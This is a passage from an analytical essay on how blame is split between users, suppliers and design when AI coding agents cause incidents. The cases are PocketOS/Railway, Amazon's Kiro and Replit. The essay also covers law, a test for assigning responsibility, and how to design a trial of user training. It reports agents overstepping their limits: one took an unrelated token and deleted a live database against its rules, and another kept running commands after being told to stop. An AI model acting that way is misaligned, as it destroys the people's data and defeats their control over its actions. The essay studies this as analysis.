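The PocketOS case is harder to judge. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. As the founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups.

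Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. That weekend, car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

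Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed and Railway for its tokens, its backups and the missing confirmation. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab points out that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway extended the delay to that interface and to backups. It also recovered the database, although Crane had initially had to use a three-month-old copy. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some culpability.

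Others put more of the responsibility on PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. That wording suggests that PocketOS granted access deliberately, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a token that the agent found. One reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, makes a more accurate criticism, saying that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave the key to their live system in a random file.

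### Was the PocketOS instruction to blame?

Ji and colleagues use PocketOS as an example of an underspecified instruction. They write that the user meant the agent to work in staging, but that it acted on live data because the instruction did not enforce this scope.

Crane hasn't published the instruction, so nobody outside the company can check whether it named the staging environment. But his account gives three reasons to doubt this reading.

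First, the agent apparently treated the volume as part of staging, a mistake that the instruction "Work only in staging" would not have corrected. When asked why afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but this one fits what happened.

Second, the agent had relevant rules. Its explanation quotes one against guessing and another against destructive commands the user hasn't requested. Crane says the rules match Cursor's published system prompt and his own project's rules. The rule against destructive commands was about git, which manages a project's history, so it didn't strictly cover a storage volume. An explicit instruction to "delete nothing at Railway" would have been clearer and might have worked.

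Third, Crane had little reason to write that sentence, because he hadn't asked for any deletion and didn't know that the token made one possible. A competent user with the same knowledge would probably have left it out too.

The missing sentence is therefore at most a small part of the explanation. Ji and colleagues also use the verb "enforce", but an instruction can't enforce anything, and their recommendations include changes to the harness and the wider system. They list Replit among earlier incidents and call underspecification a core cause of such failures, but that explanation fits Replit even worse, because that case involved eleven explicit warnings.

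### Kiro: "user error" inside the company that built the tool

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

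The Financial Times reported two incidents and quoted Amazon as attributing both to users. Amazon replied that the cause of one was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It called that event extremely limited, said no customers had enquired about it, and denied that a second event had affected AWS.

Amazon's complaint was about permissions, not the engineers' instruction, which isn't public. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't sought the second approval such changes normally need. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

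Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. The review requirement suggests that the company did not see one person's carelessness as the only problem. Amazon did not say in its statement who misconfigured the role. If an administrator set it up, the engineer who started Kiro may not have known how much the agent could do.

Amazon described a later problem in more balanced terms, attributing it to both a user's mistake and its own systems. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that, according to the company, only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said in a public statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), that its systems had allowed a user's error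 to have a broader impact than it should have.

The wording was apparently contentious inside Amazon too. According to press reports that Roytburg cites, an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Amazon disputes much of that coverage and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

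### The argument against blaming users

People in computer security had this debate long before AI agents. In "Users Are Not the Enemy" (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse examined why employees were careless with passwords. They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two organisations. Many employees had to change several passwords often, so they wrote them down or chose weak ones. Security departments told them little about real threats, so they guessed, and some of their guesses were badly wrong.

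Adams and Sasse concluded that much insecure behaviour came from rules that didn't fit people's work, and that most users would cooperate if they understood the danger. Some agent failures have similar causes. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested that people approve a harmful command more easily after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Crane also stored the token because nobody had told him what it could do.

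They still supported training, however. Along with changing the rules, they recommended teaching employees how to make usable passwords and telling them about actual threats. For agents, an employer would offer a course on what each credential lets an agent access, and would also remove the credentials nobody needs.

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had only limited control. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed operators that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not that the valve had stuck open. Operators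 acted on what the panel showed and then took much of the blame.

Amazon's first response to the Kiro outage partly fits this pattern. The company made the tool, employed the engineer and ran the permission system, yet its statement put the user's error first. However, it didn't name the engineer publicly, and it later changed the system. Crane, too, had little control over Railway's interface, but he controlled where his company kept its tokens and backups. Elish explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but her argument doesn't establish that the human nearest the failure is never at fault.

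### The argument for holding users responsible

Users also decide which tasks to delegate, how much access to give an agent and whether to read a command before approving it. They save time by taking less care over these decisions, so it seems unfair to make someone else bear the whole loss when a shortcut goes wrong. Users would also have less reason to be careful if they never bore any of the loss.

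Suppliers make a version of this argument. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS says that Kiro "puts developers in control" because users configure what it may do and it asks for authorisation by default. The argument is persuasive when a user knowingly switches that safeguard off. A programmer who disables permission checks on a machine holding live credentials, then types "clean up the old branches", has taken two avoidable risks.

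The argument depends on what the user knew and what alternatives they had. A user who accepts a known danger to save time is in a different position from one whose token had permissions the supplier never mentioned. And if approving every command makes the agent too slow to use, and the only other setting approves everything automatically, many careful people will choose it.

Suppliers' promises also affect what users can reasonably expect. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He also describes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A customer who relies on an advertised safeguard is less careless than one who was told there was none.

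### What contracts and laws require

Responsibility between a supplier and its customer usually depends first on their contract, and suppliers' standard terms tend to leave the customer with most of the risk. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users required them to evaluate output before using or sharing it, and generally capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year. Suppliers revise such terms often and usually have separate agreements for businesses, so an employer needs to check its own current contract for the liability cap, any duty to review the agent's actions and any promise to restore lost data. The contract doesn't determine what the employer owes to outsiders, such as the car-rental firms that lost their bookings.

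Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act puts a duty on employers to educate their staff about AI. It covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them under their own authority for professional purposes, such as a firm that gives its staff an agent. The article originally required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports.

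The new wording, quoted by 9am.works, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. A course that taught staff what an agent can access and how it fails would fit that definition much better than one that taught only phrasing. The duty to support literacy doesn't make an employee liable when an agent fails after the course.

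The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, everyone in California has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, but a defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the chain of causes. The bill stops defendants from presenting an AI's autonomy as such a force.

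Defendants can still contest liability under the law by presenting evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, or by arguing that somebody else was partly at fault. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS under California law, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own initiative, even though Crane stresses that it did. The company could argue that nobody in its position would have foreseen the token's powers, and that Railway and Cursor should bear part of the blame. Railway could reply that PocketOS had left the token in a file.

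The rule stops defendants from blaming an agent's autonomy, so some, such as suppliers, may blame the user's vague instruction instead. Courts and employers will need a way to judge that argument.

### A test for assigning responsibility

Three questions help to separate a user's fault from a fault in the design.

- Who knew of the hazard, or should have known?
- Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?
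- Was one ordinary mistake enough to cause it?

The second question comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose 50 programmers each ask an agent to clean up their branches once a week, and each spends ten seconds adding "only on my laptop." That takes about eight minutes a week in total. An administrator could block deletions on the server in half an hour, which would save the programmers that much time within four weeks and also work when someone forgets to add the phrase.

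The third question matters because ordinary mistakes are certain to happen in a large enough group. If people leave out an important limit once in every 1,000 instructions, 100 employees who each write ten instructions a day will do it about once a day:

100 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1

A system that turns each of those slips into lost data has a design problem, however well the employer trains people.

| Incident | Who knew of the hazard | Cheapest prevention | Was one ordinary mistake enough? |
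|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit, which had designed the shared database | Replit separates test and live data for everyone | Yes, and the user didn't even have to make it |
| PocketOS | Railway knew what the token could do; Crane says he did not | Railway applies its existing 48-hour delay to every deletion | Yes, leaving a token in a file |
| Kiro | Amazon, judging by the employee who called the outages foreseeable | Amazon requires a second approval for live systems | Apparently, a misconfigured role |

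By this test, Replit was responsible for the first incident. Amazon, as an organisation, was responsible for the third, though an engineer who knowingly skipped a required approval would share the blame. It isn't clear that any engineer did this, because Amazon announced mandatory peer review only in response to the outage.

Responsibility for the PocketOS loss is more divided. Railway could have prevented it most easily, since its website already had the delay. Cursor supplied an agent that searched for credentials nobody had given it. But Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a firm that keeps other companies' bookings could be expected to check this and store a copy elsewhere. PocketOS therefore bears a real share of the responsibility, but for how it looked after its data. A better instruction to the agent would not have met that responsibility.

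The user can also be responsible under this test. Suppose an administrator has blocked deletions on the server, and a programmer who knows why borrows a colleague's credentials to get around the block. The programmer knew of the hazard, could have avoided it without giving anything up, and could not have caused the damage through an ordinary slip alone.

### Whether training changes the answer

Training can shift some responsibility to users because it changes what they know. Before a course, a programmer may not realise that the server keeps its own copies of the branches. Afterwards, the employer can fairly expect them to tell the agent which copies they mean, at least when they have time to think.

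The same course is also written evidence of what the employer knew. A slide warning staff that the agent can delete branches on the server shows that somebody had identified the danger. If the employer could have removed that danger with half an hour's work but only warned people, its own position is harder to defend. The employer will often be liable to outsiders anyway, since many legal systems hold employers responsible for harm their employees carelessly cause at work.

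If a programmer types "clean up the old branches" and the agent deletes the server copies, the employer should look at the agent's permissions before the programmer's wording. An untrained programmer could easily forget to exclude the server copies, and the agent should not have been able to turn that omission into a loss for the whole team. A trained programmer deserves more of the criticism, but the employer still needs to fix the agent's permissions.

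## How to estimate and test the effect of a training programme

After fixing the agent's permissions, an employer still has to decide whether a course on writing instructions would prevent enough of the remaining failures to be worth the time. The employer can estimate this roughly before anyone attends, and check the estimate with a trial.

### Forecasting the benefit

A course prevents a failure only if a gap in the instruction caused it and the user has learned to fill that gap. The forecast is therefore a product of two shares:

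reduction in failures = share caused by instruction gaps × share of gaps that training closes and keeps closed

For coding work, the session logs put the first share at about 15% to 21%. Nobody has measured the second share for agents. The closest substitute comes from the programming students in the trial by Xiao and colleagues, whose best exercise raised scores by 0.24 six or seven weeks later. The group that read only a reminder gained 0.06, so the exercise added 0.18. Students started at 0.23 out of 1, which left 0.77 to gain:

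(0.24 − 0.06) ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 0.234, or 23%

15.36% × 0.234 = 3.6%

21.0% × 0.234 = 4.9%

The forecast is roughly 4% to 5% fewer failures. The next table shows how this changes if every failure of unknown cause was an instruction gap (42%), or if students had forgotten nothing. In the second case, the exercise added 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43, which is 56% of the available gain.

| Share of gaps closed | If gaps cause 15% of failures | If 21% | If 42% |
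|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (measured weeks later) | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| 56% (nothing forgotten) | 9% | 12% | 24% |

The forecast rests on several assumptions, most of which probably make it too high. It assumes that a better score on a test prompt closes the same share of gaps in everyday instructions. If only half of the improvement carries over to work, the forecast falls to about 2%. It also assumes that the agent follows every instruction the user adds. If agents break 22% of written rules, as they did in *Harness-IF*, the forecast falls from 4–5% to 3–4%. The students who stayed to the end of the trial were probably more diligent than typical employees, and nobody tested them after seven weeks.

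On the other hand, the students learned to ask a tutor for hints, whereas a course built around an employer's own systems might close more of the gaps that matter to that employer. Teaching users to state limits might also prevent some failures logged as overreach.

### Whether the forecast covers the cost

The 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied contained 16,118 failures, or 0.78 per session. Suppose a user starts 20 sessions a month and loses ten minutes to each failure. Over six months, that user has 94 failures and loses 940 minutes. The best exercise took students a median of 37 minutes, so it breaks even if it prevents

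37 ÷ 940 = 3.9% of failures.

This is close to the bottom of the forecast, and it requires the effect to last for six months. Another group of students read comic strips, which took three minutes and break even if they prevent 0.3% of failures. Their later gain exceeded the reminder's by 0.09, which gives a forecast of about 2% fewer failures. On these figures, the short reading is much more likely than the long exercise to save more time than it takes, though it prevents fewer failures. The calculation leaves out the cost of producing either one and failures that waste far more than ten minutes.

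### Designing the trial

Measuring a course's effect requires an untrained group over the same period, because agents are improving anyway and a simple before-and-after comparison would include that improvement. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, failures per message fell by about 0.00026 a day. If a course cut the rate for code editors (0.132 failures per message) by 5%, the drop would be 0.0066, which the general decline produces in about 25 days. Part of the decline reflects a shift towards command-line agents, but an employer's mix of tools will change too.

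The phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues is a good model. They randomly assigned employees to 12 groups of about 1,230 each, one for every combination of three kinds of warning, two kinds of training and two kinds of feedback. This let them test a change to the system and a change to the users on the same workforce.

An employer testing a writing course needs only four groups.

| | No system change | System change |
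|---|---|---|
| **No course** | Reminder only | Reminder and system change |
| **Course** | Reminder and course | Reminder, course and system change |

Everyone in the test gets a one-sentence reminder to name the target and the limits. In the smaller phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, the benefit came from the reminder. A reminder costs almost nothing, so the employer needs to know what the course adds to it.

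The system change must be one an administrator can switch on for only some users. For example, the harness could list everything the agent is about to delete and wait for approval. Blocking deletions on the shared server wouldn't work as a test condition, since it would protect all four groups. If that block is clearly needed, the employer should put it in place before the trial starts.

Trained programmers may pass on what they learn to untrained colleagues, or add it to a project file they share. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this kind of contamination as a reason to randomise groups instead of individuals. Where colleagues share repositories, the employer should randomise whole teams. Where they work separately, randomising individuals is more efficient.

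The tasks also need to be comparable. In the phishing trial by Ho and colleagues, differences between the emails would have hidden any effect of training if the groups had received different ones. Agent users choose their own tasks, and a course may change that choice. Suppose easy tasks fail 30% of the time, hard ones fail 50% of the time, and users delegate equal numbers of each, so 40% fail overall. A course cuts both rates by 5%, to 28.5% and 47.5%, but makes users confident enough that 60% of their tasks are now hard:

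0.4 × 28.5 + 0.6 × 47.5 = 39.9%

The course worked, yet the overall rate barely moved.

The employer can keep the mix of tasks constant by giving everyone the same few standard tasks, in random order, on a copy of a real repository. A program then compares the copy before and after each task, as in the experiments by Ji and colleagues. Users may take more care over a task they recognise as a test, so the trial should also measure real sessions, sorted by type and difficulty.

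The employer should record a month of sessions before the course, then measure again one month and six months after it. Gains from security training tend to fade within six months, so the later measurement can show whether the effect lasts. The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who skipped the course, because the employer pays for a programme that some people will skip.

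### How many users the trial needs

Suppose 40% of sessions contain a failure and the employer wants to detect a fall to 38%, a relative cut of 5%. The 40% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In the session logs, the chance of a failure was 51.9% after a session that contained one and 33.6% after a session that didn't. If those chances are stable, the overall rate is

0.336 ÷ (1 − 0.519 + 0.336) = 41%.

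By convention, a trial should have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. It should also use a 5% significance level, so that it raises a false alarm only one time in twenty when there is no effect. Rutterford and colleagues give the formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂. At these settings, the number of sessions in each group is

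7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.02² = about 9,300.

This treats every session as independent, but sessions from the same person resemble each other. Twenty sessions from one careless user contain less information than one session from each of twenty users. To allow for this, Rutterford and colleagues multiply by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 sessions each and an assumed correlation of 0.1:

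1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

9,300 × 2.9 = about 27,000 sessions, or 1,350 users per group.

"Group" here means everyone with the course or everyone without it. In the four-group design, each cell needs about 675 users, and the same 2,700 people also test the system change. Three separate groups of 1,350 would need about 4,050 people. The smaller total is enough only if the course and the system change don't interfere much with each other. If both close the same gaps, the course will look less effective among users who also have the system change.

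The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one thing from the 1,350-user calculation.

| Assumption | Sessions per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sessions per user, correlation 0.1 | 27,000 | 1,350 |
| Correlation of 0.18 | 41,000 | 2,060 |
| Sessions spread very unevenly among users | 46,000 | 2,290 |
| Ten-person teams, correlation of 0.02 between colleagues | 61,000 | 3,030 |
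| 100 sessions per user | 102,000 | 1,020 |
| 20 earlier sessions per user as a baseline | 19,000 | 940 |
| Failures fall by 3.6%, not 5% | 53,000 | 2,630 |
| Failed sessions fall from 40% to 30% | 1,000 | 51 |

The correlation of 0.18 is the difference between the two chances above (0.519 − 0.336). It describes consecutive sessions in one repository, and sessions further apart are probably less alike. "Very unevenly" means the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the mean. The baseline row is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between a user's underlying failure rates in one period and the next.

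Recording five times as many sessions per user reduces the number of users needed by only a quarter. With a correlation of 0.1 between a user's sessions, the test needs at least about 930 users, however many sessions the employer records. Recording baseline sessions before the training helps more, because the employer can then compare each user with their own past.

Even 1,350 users may be too few. Sessions with failures had nearly two each on average, and a session counts as clean only if the course prevents all of them. Preventing 5% of failures would therefore turn less than 5% of failed sessions into clean ones. Some users will also leave, and if a fifth are gone by the sixth month, the employer has to start with about 1,690 to finish with 1,350.

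For an employer with 200 users, half of them trained, the smallest fall in the failure rate that a trial could reliably detect is from 40% to about 33%. That is a relative cut of 18%, which is larger than all but the most optimistic figure in the forecast table. A null result would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the course works. A trial with the same 200 users could easily detect a system change that cut failures to 30%.

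A small employer can still test whether people write better instructions. Suppose 31% of untrained users and 47% of trained users state the important limit on a standard task, the same rates as students weeks after the reminder and the best exercise, respectively. With two tasks per user and a correlation of 0.3 between a user's results, about 93 users per group would be enough to detect the difference. The employer can drop the course if instructions don't improve, but an improvement wouldn't show whether failures fell.

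### Why no ordinary trial can show that training prevents disasters

The session logs contain 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage, or 0.053% of sessions. To detect a halving of that rate, the formula gives about 88,000 sessions per group before any allowance for clustering. At 20 sessions per user, that is 4,400 users per group, and the comparison would depend on roughly 47 cases in the untrained group and 24 in the trained group.

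Halving these cases is also far more than anyone should expect from training. If training reduced them by 5%, the forecast for failures in general, the trial would need more than 11 million sessions per group. The real effect may be even smaller, because most of the 11 agents had crossed a limit that was already explicit.

A clean record after a course proves very little. If 100 trained users complete 2,000 sessions without a disaster, the chance of that happening with no benefit from the course is

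(1 − 0.00053)²⁰⁰⁰ = 34%.

If 2,000 sessions produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000), almost three times the rate Tang and colleagues observed. An employer therefore has no good reason to accept a supplier's claim that its course prevents disasters unless the supplier can cite a trial with hundreds of thousands of sessions.

More common events can serve as warning signs, such as a permission setting blocking an agent from deleting live data. Fewer of these events would be encouraging, though they may not have the same causes as the disasters. The employer can also count how many agents hold credentials that would let them delete live data. It can remove this risk without running a trial by reducing that number to zero.

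### What not to measure alone

Course scores measure only whether people learned the material. They are useful mainly for rejecting a course, since people who can't write better instructions in a test are unlikely to write them at work.

Confidence is a worse guide, because it can rise without any training in the skill. People also misjudge their own results. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed the coding tool Cursor had cut their time on tasks by 20%, when it had added 19%. Current agents are far more capable than the one in that experiment, but this misjudgement is a good reason not to ask trained users how much time they have saved.

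Reported failures can mislead in the opposite direction, making a good course look harmful. Suppose 40 of every 100 sessions fail and users notice 60% of those failures, which produces 24 reports. A course cuts the failures to 38 and teaches users to notice 70%:

38 × 0.70 = 26.6 reports

Reports rise by 11% although failures have fallen by 5%. Reports have also risen after training in hospitals. The controlled study *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* found that incident reports by doctors in specialist training rose from 19 to 44 in the eight months after a safety course began, and stayed at that level for another eight. Doctors who had not taken the course also reported more. Randomising teams is meant to limit this kind of contamination. The review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* cites a study in which trained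 respondents were almost three times more likely to submit incident reports.

*Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* warns that employers may abandon a programme that works because they mistake better reporting for a decline in safety. It recommends measuring the reporting rate beforehand and tracking independent signs of safety. But employers can't assume that a rise in reports is a good sign, and a flat count is just as hard to interpret. In *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training*, staff felt less blamed for reporting incidents after the training, but the number of reports did not rise.

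The main measure should therefore not depend on users noticing failures. For standard tasks, a program can check what the agent changed. For real sessions, a model that isn't told who took the course can search the full log for failures, whether or not the user objected, and people can check a sample of its judgments. Some failures that users don't notice won't show up in the log either, but the search should miss about the same share in each group. User reports remain useful for finding hazards to fix.

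### Rules for continuing, changing or stopping

The employer should write down its decision rules before seeing any results, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the course. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) describes a traffic-light system for the early phase of a medical trial, in which researchers stop if a problem can't be fixed, amend the trial if it can, and otherwise continue. In one example, a trial of obesity surgery, more patients were eligible than the researchers had expected but fewer agreed to take part. The researchers lowered their recruitment targets and went ahead.

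The first check, after about two months, should cover only whether the trial is running properly. If only 70% of the trained group finish the course, a 2-point effect shrinks to about 1.4 points and the trial needs twice as many users. The remedy is to shorten the course or give people time for it. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* advises giving a reason for each threshold for proceeding and warns that a trial can miss a rigid threshold by chance.

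The decision about the programme comes after six months. If failed sessions fall in proportion to failures, the 37-minute course breaks even at 3.9% of 40%, or about 1.6 percentage points. A trial with 1,350 users per group measures the effect to within about 1.4 points either way, which leads to these rules:

| Fall in failed sessions, compared with no course | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points or more | Continue | The course probably pays for itself, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation |
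| 0.2 to 1.6 points | Change it and test again | The course may help, but perhaps not enough to justify 37 minutes |
| Less than 0.2 points | Stop | Even the top of the likely range is below the break-even point |

An employer with a shorter course, costlier failures or fewer users should recalculate these thresholds.

What to change depends on the other results. If the effect was present after one month but gone by the sixth, a three-minute refresher is worth trying before repeating the whole course. If trained users write good instructions on the standard tasks but not in real sessions, they know what to do but lack the time or the habit. More teaching won't solve that, but a standing instruction or a question from the agent might.

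If the system change prevents more failures per hour of staff time than the course does, the employer should pay for that change first, and keep the course only if users who had both did better than users who had the system change alone. If trained users delegate riskier work or approve more harmful commands than untrained users, the employer should suspend the course without waiting for the sixth month.
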